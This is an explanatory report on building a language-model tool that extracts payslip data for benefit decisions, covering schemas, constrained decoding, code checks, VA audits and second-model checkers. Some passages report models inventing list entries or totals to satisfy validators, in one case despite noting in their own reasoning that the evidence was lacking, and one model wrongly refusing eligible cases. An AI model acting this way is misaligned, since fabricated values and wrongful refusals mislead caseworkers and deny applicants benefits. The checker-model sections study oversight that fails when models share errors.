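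Retrying can also make a correct output wrong. If the validator rejects a list for having fewer than three entries and the document contains only one, the model can pass only by adding two. Barali and Paudel sent one error message for each list that fell short of the stated minimum. Before the retry, 10.0% of these lists from Qwen3.5-9B and 14.0% of those from Kimi K3 had too many entries. Afterwards, the shares were 69.0% and 78.3%. Similarly, a message such as "year-to-date pay must be a number" could lead a model to replace a correct null with an invented total. The county can safely retry after a missing bracket, but if a value is missing from the payslip, the engineer needs to correct the schema.

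### Constrained decoding, token by token

Before the first case, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which text may come next at any point. One program for this, Outlines, turns the schema into a finite state machine, which works like a map: each permitted token leads from one position to the next. Generation then repeats four steps:

1. The model computes a probability for every token, as usual.
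2. The software looks up which tokens the grammar permits at this point and sets the probability of all the others to zero. This is called masking.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the output and moves to the next position in the grammar.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, and *V* is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token is

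*p*(*t*) ÷ Σ *p*(*u*), summed over every token *u* in *V*.

The payslip record has to begin with an opening brace, so the software blocks everything else, including a polite opening sentence. Real choices begin with the values. Suppose the output has reached pay frequency, the photograph has cut off the footer that states it, and the engineer forgot to put "not stated" on the list. The invented probabilities for the next token are as follows:

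| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| weekly | 0.16 | Yes | 0.40 |
| monthly | 0.12 | Yes | 0.30 |
| every | 0.08 | Yes | 0.20 |
| twice | 0.04 | Yes | 0.10 |

The probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to 0.40, so the probability of "weekly" rises from 0.16 to 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 0.40, and it becomes the most likely token. If the software picks it, the record shows $1,150 a week, or $4,983.33 a month, and the tool recommends denying an eligible applicant. The case software receives a valid record that doesn't show that "unknown" had a probability of 0.60.

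Adding "not stated" to the list makes the right answer possible but not necessarily likely. Masking works on characters and ignores meaning, so it does not transfer the probability of "unknown" to "not stated". If "unknown" had a probability of 0.58 and "not" had 0.02, then "not" would still have less than 0.05 after rescaling. The prompt therefore has to name the option and explain when to use it, so that the model gives it a high probability before masking.

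Some models ignore the option to report insufficient evidence even when the schema includes it. Usman ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding and allowed "insufficient evidence" or null in each field. In about 200 attempts, the models never used this option in the three most important fields, although they used it 12 times in a less important one.

The grammar allows any number or null for gross pay. It doesn't depend on the payslip, so it accepts 1150 and 1750 alike.

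Constrained decoding adds little time. Chavan found that compiling a schema took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average with Outlines, depending on the model, and only 4 to 8 milliseconds with a newer program, XGrammar. The county has one schema for all its cases, so it could compile it once and reuse it. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that generation took 1.05 to 1.27 times as long with constrained decoding.

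Commercial providers offer constrained decoding as "structured output", but they support only part of the JSON Schema standard. In the *ExtractBench* tests, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected a 31-field schema for résumés, although their models returned valid output for it 62% of the time when the schema was in the prompt. Across the whole benchmark, 51% of outputs were valid with the schema in the prompt, compared with 37% with structured output. Barali and Paudel found that Amazon's Bedrock service could not enforce a minimum list length above one.

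The county's schema is much simpler than these, but its engineer still has to check that the provider enforces the date pattern. A program should also validate every record, since the provider may not enforce every rule and the model may reach its output limit before completing the record.

### What a schema fixes and what it leaves

Chavan tested five small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 14 tasks such as extracting data from a receipt. Without constrained decoding, each model's output fitted the schema on 11 to 14 of the tasks (78.6% to 100%). Constrained decoding raised this to all 14 for every model. It also improved some of the content. Two models had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number, and their score on that task rose from zero to full marks.

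Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email. The smallest model returned only the search, which was valid because the schema required at least one action. Another model returned both, but the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because the scoring checked only that the email contained text. Fourteen tasks are too few to estimate an error rate, but these cases show that a schema can correct a value's type without making the model carry out the whole instruction.

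*The Structured Output Benchmark* tests whether values are correct on a larger scale. JigsawStack, which wrote it, has an interest in the result because the ranking includes its own extraction model, although that model came sixth of 21. GPT-5.4 produced valid output for 99.97% of 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, but got every value in the record right for only 48.6%. GLM-4.7, the most accurate model on individual values, got 83.0% of them exactly right. Invalid outputs scored zero, but 97.2% of GLM-4.7's outputs were valid, so invalid outputs account for at most about 3 of the 17 percentage points it lost.

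The 83.0% score is still a poor predictor of performance on payslips. JigsawStack turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and many questions required combining facts from two passages. The scoring was also strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American". With partial credit for overlapping words, GLM-4.7 scored 88.4%. For the image questions, the models received text that other software had extracted, so those scores do not measure how well the models read a photograph.

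Enforcing the schema barely changed the accuracy of the values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* compared three models with and without enforcement on 115 meeting transcripts. Enforcement changed the share of exact values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Verma tested function calls, in which a model names a program to run and its inputs, and found that enforcement left the share of correct calls unchanged for two models whose calls were already valid.

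Models struggle to produce even valid output when a schema is very large. In *ExtractBench*, six models produced no valid output in 42 attempts on company filings, which had 369 fields. The providers' structured modes did not help. A complete answer took about 24,400 tokens. Across the benchmark, the most common failures were empty responses and stray commas before a closing bracket. The credit agreements were much longer than the filings but had only 13 fields, and the four models that could open them got 81% to 87% of those fields right. Output length mattered more than document length. An agency with a very long form could try splitting it into several short schemas, though the benchmark did not test this.

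The sports results in the same benchmark had the opposite problem, with 90% of outputs valid but a pass rate of only 12.5%. The models got individual values wrong less often than that pass rate suggests, because the scoring can fail a whole list of athletes for a structural fault even when most of its values are right. An agency whose records contain lists should also measure the error rate for individual values.

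Constrained decoding can make a tool less accurate even as more of its outputs fit the schema. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave simple puzzles to three very small models, none above 1.7 billion parameters. Enforcing a schema with a single field for the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and valid but wrong outputs rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

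In a second test, one of these models turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of them right when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0% when software enforced the schema, although all the outputs were valid under both methods. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. An office that checked only whether its software accepted the records would have missed these errors.

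### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Ray's results are part of a dispute that began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024). The paper reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter formats did more harm. One possible reason is that each token can depend only on the text before it. A model that writes out its working first can use it to reach the answer, but it can't do this if the format has room only for the answer.

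Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested this on 100 competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o solved 56.3% in free text and 17.0% when the JSON contained only the answer. When the JSON also had a field for reasoning, it solved 58.7%. The drop in that test therefore came from the lack of space for reasoning rather than from JSON itself.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested why asking for a format can lower accuracy, using ten models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They compared free answers with answers in a format that was either only requested in the prompt or enforced by software. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average, by 0.9 to 6.6 points with a request and 2.3 to 8.7 points with enforcement. Since most of the loss appeared without enforcement, they concluded that the request was the main cause. Three of the four closed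 models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, had no average loss from the request, while the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2 points.

Verma reached the opposite conclusion about the cause. On 200 school mathematics questions, requesting JSON raised the scores of two open-weight models and lowered a third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered scores by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

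Qwen3-8B is the only model tested in both studies. Requesting JSON lowered its score by 9.1 points on the competition mathematics used by Lee and colleagues but raised it by 4.2 points on Verma's easier questions. Task difficulty may therefore explain part of the disagreement, and the models clearly differ too. An office that plans to use an open-weight model should run its own test cases with and without schema enforcement.

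Fan also found that the effect of JSON depends on how difficult the problems are. On school mathematics, JSON changed the accuracy of four models by no more than 4 points. On the competition problems, a long and detailed JSON form cut Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of that loss occurred because 49% of the answers hit the output limit. With four times the limit, Haiku scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without reaching the limit.

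A shorter form with one field for reasoning did not reduce Haiku's accuracy. That may be why Lee and colleagues, who used simple forms, found no loss of accuracy for the same model.

The evidence that the long form doesn't affect stronger models is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well with the long form as without it in Fan's main results, but it scored only 60% and 63% in two later runs. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers and kept the original result. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 harder problems, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. Both models are older than Claude Opus 5, which led the food assistance benchmark in October 2026, so an office using a newer model has to test it for itself.

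The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason before it writes the structured output. One way is to make two calls, the first for a free-form answer and the second to convert that answer to JSON. Lee and colleagues tried this with the open-weight models on 72 combinations of model, task and format. Accuracy clearly improved in 42 and clearly worsened in two. Turning on a model's built-in reasoning, which comes before the visible answer, improved accuracy in 43 combinations but reduced it in 11. In Fan's tests, letting the models reason first recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

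For the invented county, this matters most for the recommendation. The model mainly copies the ten fields from the page, but the recommendation requires multiplying $1,150 by 26, dividing by 12 and comparing the result with $2,500. If the model does this arithmetic, the schema should put a field for the calculation before the recommendation, because a calculation that comes afterwards cannot affect it. The county could instead leave the arithmetic to code.

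However, having a model reason first does not prevent it from inventing entries. When Barali and Paudel turned on reasoning for Qwen3.5-9B and the schema stated a minimum list length, the share of lists with too many entries rose from 43–47% to 81–83%. For nearly nine in ten of these lists, the model wrote in its reasoning that the document held too few items, but still added extra entries.

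## Checking the values with code and records

A record that fits the schema can still contain wrong values, and ordinary code can find some of them without calling a model again. Suppose the invented applicant's payslip covers 1 to 14 June 2026, and the tool returns a valid record with three errors:

| Field | On the payslip | In the record | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment date | 19 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | The model dropped a digit |
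| Pay frequency | Every two weeks | Every two weeks | |
| Gross pay | $1,150 | $1,750 | Text extraction misread the photograph |
| Deductions | $230 | $230 | |
| Net pay | $920 | $920 | |
| Year-to-date gross pay | Cut off | $14,950 | The model invented a total |

As before, only the misread gross pay changes the recommendation.

### Checks on a single record

The simplest check compares each value with a plausible range, such as $50 to $10,000 for two weeks' gross pay. It would catch $115,000, which is what $1,150.00 becomes if extraction loses the decimal point. All three errors in this record pass, because $1,750 is an ordinary wage. Narrower limits would catch more misreadings but also flag more people whose pay really is unusual.

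Checking the arithmetic between fields is more powerful. Net pay should equal gross pay minus deductions, but here $1,750 − $230 is $1,520, and the record lists $920. The check doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong, so someone has to look at the payslip. On a retry, the model could change net pay to $1,520 whether or not that matches the payslip. Some accurate records also fail, for example when an employer adds a travel refund to net pay. If 2% of payslips include one, the county gets 200 false alarms a month.

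Date checks flag the payment on 9 June because the pay period had not ended, but some employers pay early. Comparing the dates with the pay frequency is more useful. It would have caught the error if the model had returned "weekly" for this 14-day period, which would have doubled the applicant's calculated monthly income. The comparison can't always confirm the pay frequency, because an employer who pays twice a month also has a 14-day period from 15 to 28 February.

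A lookup in official records costs more, because the office needs staff to investigate mismatches and access to another agency's data. Suppose employers in the invented county report wages to the state every quarter. The applicant had seven paydays between January and March, and the state has $8,050 on file, or $1,150 for each, which contradicts the $1,750. A raise or a new job would produce the same kind of mismatch, so staff should look again rather than refuse the application because of it.

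A quotation check requires the model to copy the passage that supports each value. A program then tests whether the passage occurs in the extracted text and whether the value occurs in the passage. The invented $14,950 fails because nothing on the payslip supports it. The payment date also fails, provided the program can convert "06/19/2026" into the record's format. The gross pay passes because the extraction software had already written 1,750 into the text.

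| Check | Gross pay of $1,750 | Payment on 9 June | Invented total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Arithmetic | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Dates | Passes | Flagged | Passes |
| Wage records | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| Quotation | Passes | Flagged | Flagged |

Some errors pass nearly all of these checks. If an upload contains payslips from a parent and child with the same name, and the tool reads the wrong one, the values are plausible, add up and appear in the source. A wage lookup by Social Security number might expose the mistake, but a lookup by name might not. Omissions are also hard to catch with these checks, since a quotation check covers only what the model reported.

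A quotation check that is too strict can make extraction worse. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) tried one with an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters. The check rejected correct values whose quotations were not exact, and extraction scored 45%, against 60% with the model alone. The county's check should therefore ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, and the county should use its test set to count how many correct values the check rejects. A genuine match can also mislead. Handschuh and colleagues warn that a search for "admitted" succeeds on "not admitted".

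### Checks on a whole batch

Some faults are easy to see only when staff compare many records, such as a month's worth. For example, the VA contract tool valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Suppose a gross pay of exactly $1,480 normally appears on five of the invented county's payslips a month. If applicants' wages are independent of each other, it would appear on 20 or more by chance about once in three million months. The repeated figure could still be correct, for instance if a factory laid off a whole shift on the same wage, so staff should check a few of the payslips before concluding that the model made an error.

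The office can also compare totals from month to month, including the number of empty values in each field. The county's tool recommends about 2,000 denials a month, and chance alone would rarely change that by more than 80. A jump to 2,300 would mean that the applicants, the documents or the tool had changed. A steady total doesn't prove that the tool is accurate, because the 2,000 already include the 150 wrongful denials it makes every month.

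### Letting code apply the rule

None of these checks tests whether the model applied the eligibility rule correctly. The simplest remedy is not to ask it to. The model extracts the facts, and a short program computes the recommendation:

```python
PAYDAYS = {"weekly": 52, "every two weeks": 26,
           "twice a month": 24, "monthly": 12}

def recommend(gross_pay, pay_frequency):
    if gross_pay is None or pay_frequency not in PAYDAYS:
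        return "refer to a caseworker"
    monthly_income = gross_pay * PAYDAYS[pay_frequency] / 12
    return "eligible" if monthly_income < 2500 else "ineligible"
```

For $1,150 every two weeks, this gives $2,491.67 and "eligible" every time. Staff can read the rule, test it and change the income limit in one place. But the program cannot detect a wrong input, so if it receives $1,750 instead of $1,150, it recommends a denial.

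Writing the rule as code also exposes questions that the policy never settled. Suppose two people each earn a $30,000 salary, exactly $2,500 a month. The one paid $576.92 weekly has a calculated monthly income of $2,499.99 and is eligible, but the one paid $1,153.85 every two weeks has a calculated monthly income of $2,500.01 and is not. The code follows the policy in both cases, so an official has to decide how to treat the rounding.

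The argument for this design used to be that models were bad at applying rules. In July 2025, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models calculated fewer than a third of simplified US federal tax returns correctly, partly because they misused the tax tables. Newer models are much better, and the remaining problem is harder to identify. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right on one invented set of rules. All seven errors were wrongful refusals, and ten more attempts at each produced no correct answer. A prompt written to fix the problem reduced the wrongful refusals to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

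By April most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name was the same. An office that had tested the model in March would not have known that its test results were out of date, and the next unannounced change could increase failures.

Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, the company that makes the rule engine they tested. The engine matched all 225 reference answers in the main benchmark, as expected, because those answers follow from the same formal rules that it executes. Their comparison on 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent set of legal tasks, is better evidence. There, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models, though GPT-5.4's largest deficits came mainly from its sensitivity to prompt format.

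Handschuh and colleagues found that the benefit of combining a model with rules depends on the question. On a collection of 100 agreements in 376 documents, a model alone correctly answered questions about single decisions and even chains of four steps, but when asked to list every agreement that met some condition, it got none of six lists exactly right. When the model extracted the facts and a set of rules then compiled the lists, all ten answers were correct. Extraction cost 43.6 cents once, while each question put to the model alone cost 1.2 cents, so the combined method becomes cheaper only after about 36 questions.

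A middle course is to let the model write and run new code for each task. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026), a paper from the research company Mathematica, tested this on 35 statistical tasks using data from a large US household survey. The models could only reason in one condition, but could read the data and run Python code in the other. According to a summary of the work, also titled *Trusting your LLM* (Nigenda, Dotter and Burns, 2026), accuracy with code ranged from 75% to 92% across models on descriptive tasks, such as estimating the size of a group. ChatGPT 5.1 got all the causal tasks right, which involved estimating the effect of one thing on another. Without code, the errors were often large enough to change a decision-maker's conclusion.

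The comparison overstates the value of code because the models without code also lacked the survey data needed to calculate the estimates. Even with both the data and the code, models got 8% to 25% of the descriptive tasks wrong, which is the more useful result for an agency. A county that applies one rule 10,000 times a month is better off with a program that a person has checked once than with a new program for each applicant.

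### Turning policy into code

Real benefit rules are much longer than five lines of Python, and somebody has to translate them into code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments in 2024 and early 2025 in which Georgetown University researchers tested whether language models could help translate the rules for SNAP and Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

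In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Relying on its training alone, it got none of the income and asset limits right for any of the three states, though it did well on rules that are the same nationwide. When software retrieved passages from the states' policy documents and added them to the prompt, accuracy reached 100% in nearly every category. One exception was how long households in Georgia stay approved before they must renew. The relevant passage was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong value instead of leaving the rule blank.

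Writing a working program was harder. The researchers gave GPT-4o a verified excerpt of Georgia's policy and asked for Python code to decide whether a SNAP applicant has to register for work. They tried three methods:

| Method | Did the code run? | Were its decisions correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A short prompt | Yes, but unstably | No |
| A detailed prompt with eight steps | Yes | Partly |
| A summary, then an outline of the logic, then code | No | No |

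The short prompt produced a program that crashed on some 16- and 17-year-olds because it used their school status without collecting it. Working in stages worked less well, because each stage lost details that the next one needed. The outline exempted everyone who cared for another person, while the policy exempts only those caring for a child under six or someone incapacitated. That mistake would give some carers the wrong answer without crashing the program.

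These results are old and come from one model and one small program. The researchers graded the program by hand because they had no test cases written by policy experts. Models now write far better code. In five recent trials by Handschuh and colleagues, a model turned a policy sentence into a rule, and a program tested each draft against six cases hidden from the model. All five trials ended with a rule that passed, though two needed one correction. But the policy sentence only required a receipt for claims above 500 francs, which is much simpler than Georgia's work rules.

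A stronger model also does not remove the need for test cases, because a draft can pass them all and still be wrong in a situation they don't cover. If a programmer wrote "at most $2,500" instead of "below $2,500" in the county's rule, the error would affect only people at exactly the limit, such as someone paid $1,250 twice a month. The county needs a test case at exactly that limit, and one on each side of every other boundary in the policy.

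### Automated survivor claims at Veterans Affairs

Since 2020, the VA has used coded rules rather than a language model to approve survivors' benefits for families of veterans whose deaths resulted from military service. The system extracts data from scanned death certificates and application forms, applies rules that staff wrote in advance, authorises the payment and produces the letter. It either grants a claim or passes it to staff, so it does not refuse anyone itself.

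For its April 2026 audit, VA OIG examined 160 of about 8,100 automated grants from September 2023 to August 2024. Half of the sample involved deaths linked to high blood pressure, because early tests had suggested a higher risk of error in those cases. The available evidence supported most of the grants, but nine led to improper payments.

After weighting the two halves, auditors estimated the total at $6.7 million, with a 90% interval of $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The headline figure of at least $2.7 million is a cautious lower bound. It includes both underpayments and overpayments, although *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes the whole sum as overpayments.

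In one case, a veteran died in 2023 of respiratory failure and chronic lung disease. Pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) contributed to the death but had no established link to military service, according to CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans. The veteran also had hypertension, which was recognised as service-connected. This is a different condition, and connecting it to pulmonary hypertension would have required a medical opinion. The system treated the two as the same, and Nieberg reports that it approved $22,692 within two days.

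The audit does not explain how the software matched the two terms. A search for the word "hypertension" would have found it in both, just as a search for "admitted" finds "not admitted". A quotation check would also have passed, because the word was on the death certificate. The rule needed to match whole diagnoses and send any near match to a person.

Errors were far more common in the paperwork than in the payments. At least 8,000 of the 8,100 grants, or about 98%, had a legal or procedural defect in the decision or the letter. Most of those families were entitled to the money, so WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* is wrong to call the claims ruined. The auditors estimated that about 88% of the letters left out findings in the family's favour, which the law requires them to include because those findings bind later decision-makers.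 Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. An analyst had reported that fault in April 2020, the month before the rollout began, and the department closed the report the same month without changing anything.

Reviewers missed these defects because their checklist for automated claims mainly covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules. It did not cover whether the letter met the law. VBA replied that checklists for manual claims are designed to catch variation between people, which automation does not have. That is true, but it also makes coded errors more damaging, because a paragraph missing from a template is missing from every letter, while a caseworker would forget it only in some.

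VBA maintained that its automated decisions complied with all legal requirements, but it agreed to revise the checklist and set a target date of 31 October 2026 for improving the letters. The auditors also reviewed 20 newer decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

Coded rules can help check explanations as well as decisions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that compares the reason a California agency gave for a food assistance decision with coded eligibility rules and the facts in the appeal record.

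### Missing evidence in disability claims

The VA uses a different tool for disability claims, Automated Decision Support, which it introduced in December 2021. An employee decides the claim, but the tool influences the decision. It scans medical records for keywords and data points, writes a summary and orders another examination if it finds too little evidence.

In November 2026, The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, reported that the VA's errors in collecting evidence had risen from about 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to 329,000 in 2026. The investigation, which KSL ran under the title *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, does not identify a language model in the tool. The VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors, and that more errors are being found because the number of denials sent to a senior reviewer quadrupled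 between 2020 and 2026.

That growth could account for most of the fivefold rise in the count, but it does not explain why the share of decisions that reviewers sent back rose from 23% in 2021 to 35% in 2026. Like the VA's accuracy rates, these figures combine claims that went through the tool with claims that did not. They also cover only decisions that veterans challenged, and the kinds of claims may have changed. The higher share is a good reason to investigate the tool, but it cannot show how many of the errors the tool caused.

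Individual cases show that the tool's summaries can be wrong. In 2025, after the VA had denied a veteran's asthma claim without an examination, an appeals judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's treatment records. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often misses details. To catch such omissions, a program would have to list every document in the file and flag any that the summary does not mention. It could still miss an important detail left out of the summary if the document containing it was mentioned.

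## Adding a second model as a checker

Coded checks miss the many wrong values that don't break a rule. For example, if a payslip shows gross pay but not deductions or net pay, and the tool misreads the gross pay as $1,750, the amount is plausible and there is no sum to test. A second model can read the payslip again. A checker model like this examines or repeats the tool's work on live cases, unlike a grader model, which marks answers during testing. How much a checker helps depends mainly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the tool.

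### Blind repetition, review and voting

In blind repetition, the checker receives the payslip and the instructions but not the tool's answer, and a program compares the two results. In a review, the checker sees the payslip and the tool's answer, and either accepts the answer or rejects it. In a vote, three or more models answer separately and a program keeps the most common answer.

| Arrangement | Extra cost | What it catches | What it misses |
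|---|---|---|---|
| Blind repetition | One full answer per case, and staff time whenever the answers differ | Any error the checker does not repeat, including omissions | Errors that both models make |
| Review | One short verdict per case, and staff time for every rejection | Errors the checker recognises when it sees them | Errors that look right to the checker |
| Vote | At least two full answers per case | Errors that only a minority of the models make | Errors that most of the models make |

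A vote always produces an answer, so it needs no staff time, but it also does not flag doubtful cases unless the office sends split votes to a person.

Running the same model twice is a weak check for errors. *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions* (2026), a study of extracting facts from judgments, found that repeated runs of one model generally agreed more with each other than with other models or the human reference answers. If a tool makes the same errors on 12 payslips in every run, comparing the runs would not reveal any of them.

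A different model can't help either if it receives the same faulty input. If extraction software turns $1,150 into $1,750 and both models work from the extracted text, both will report $1,750. The county could avoid this by giving the checker the photograph. *EviSearch* (2026), a system for collecting results from clinical trial reports, similarly gives one model whole pages with their figures and the other only the text of pages selected by a search. Their errors therefore overlap only partly.

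### What a checker would catch in the invented county

Suppose the checker is as accurate as the tool, so each gives a wrong recommendation in 300 of the 10,000 cases a month. If their errors were independent, the checker would also be wrong on 3% of the tool's 300 errors, so only 9 would pass unnoticed. Staff would have to review 582 disagreements, 291 from errors by the tool and 291 from errors by the checker.

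Now suppose that the checker repeats 40% of the tool's errors:

| | Checker is right | Checker is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | 9,520 | 180 | 9,700 |
| Tool is wrong | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 9,700 | 300 | 10,000 |

This time 120 errors pass, about 13 times as many as with independent errors. The program flags 360 cases, and in half of them the tool was right and the checker wrong. If staff resolved every flagged case correctly, the error rate would fall from 3% to 1.2%. But if half of the remaining errors were wrongful denials, there would still be 60 a month, above the county's limit of 50.

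Agreement between the models is a misleading measure of quality here. They agree on 96.4% of cases when they share errors and on 94.2% when they don't, so an office that picked its checker for a high rate of agreement could end up with the one that misses the most errors.

The program should compare the extracted fields as well as the recommendations. There are only two possible recommendations, so when both models are wrong they always agree, and comparing recommendations misses the error. Comparing the fields can still catch it. If both models wrongly recommend a denial but one reads an amount as $1,750 and the other as $1,780, the mismatch shows that at least one of them misread it. The comparison needs the same matching rules as the test set, or staff will spend their time reviewing trivial differences such as "Acme Inc" and "Acme Incorporated".

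### How often models share errors

Some systems rely on the assumption that the models' errors are independent. In *Double Triangle Annotation*, Yi (2026) had pairs of models copy entries from French medical directories of 1887–1906. The system accepted a field when both models gave the same text and sent the rest to a person, so more than 85% of the 13,595 fields needed no human check. Yi estimated the rate of unnoticed errors at 0.4% by multiplying the two models' error rates, 8.7% and 4.4%, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Yi therefore recommends having people check a random sample of the fields on which the models agree.

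A small medical study shows how far off that estimate can be. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 48 fields from eight papers on knee surgery, without access to each other's output. Of the 384 fields, GPT-5.2 got 25 wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 21 wrong. If the errors had been independent, both models would have been wrong on about 1.4 fields (25 × 21 ÷ 384), but both were wrong on 15, or 60% of the fields that GPT-5.2 got wrong. The models may have given different wrong answers on some of those 15 fields, and a comparison would still have flagged those.

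The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields, or 95.1%, but the counts in its results add up to only 339, or 88.3%. Its cost figures are still useful. The two models together cost $3.22 for all eight papers, about 40 cents each, and a payslip should cost less because it is far shorter than a surgical paper. For an office, the main cost of a checker is likely to be the staff time spent on flagged cases.

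*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

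These percentages measure how often two wrong answers match, so they don't estimate the 40% in the county example, which is how often the checker fails on cases that the tool gets wrong. They matter most for fields such as gross pay, where a comparison misses an error only when both models give the same wrong value.

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the 71-model leaderboard, accuracy had a larger effect than coming from the same company.

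Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a stricter measure. Like kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, here defined as the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

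Those models date from early 2025 or before, and the study shows a correlation without establishing its cause. Still, it gives an office reason to doubt that two of today's best models will make different mistakes just because they come from different companies.

### How much a larger panel adds

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If *k* models have errors with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

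*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent models. A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors say nothing about another's, and 1 means that they always fall on the same cases. The formula comes from survey statistics, where nine interviews in one household tell a pollster less than nine interviews in different homes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer to each of 1,000 items. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models counted as

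9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 = 2.18 votes.

The first five models already supplied 1.96 of those votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the vote did worse than the best model, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. People may also disagree on some of these 29 items, because the reference answer was only their majority view.

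The correlation between the errors of the invented county's two models is almost the same. Each model is wrong in 3% of cases and both are wrong in 1.2%, so ρ = (0.012 − 0.03²) ÷ (0.03 × 0.97) = 0.38. Together they count as about 1.45 independent votes.

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they tried to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. An experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that the versions often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. Combining the outputs of five programs by vote raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had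 failed independently, and this percentage fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

### The co-failure rate

The correlation between the errors of each pair of models doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose the county runs three models, each wrong on 300 cases, and every pair shares 120 errors, a correlation of 0.38. If all three pairs share the same 120 cases, the vote gets those 120 wrong. If each pair shares a different 120 cases, the vote gets 360 wrong, more than any of the models alone.

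The difference is in the co-failure rate, β, the share of cases on which every model is wrong. It is 1.2% when the shared errors coincide and zero when they don't. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that β limits every method that ends by choosing one of the models' answers. When every model is wrong, the chosen answer is wrong too, so accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. The limit applies to voting and to routing, in which software sends each case to the model most likely to get it right.

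A low co-failure rate makes improvement possible but does not guarantee it. In the example with β = 0, a perfect router would make no errors, while the vote makes 360.

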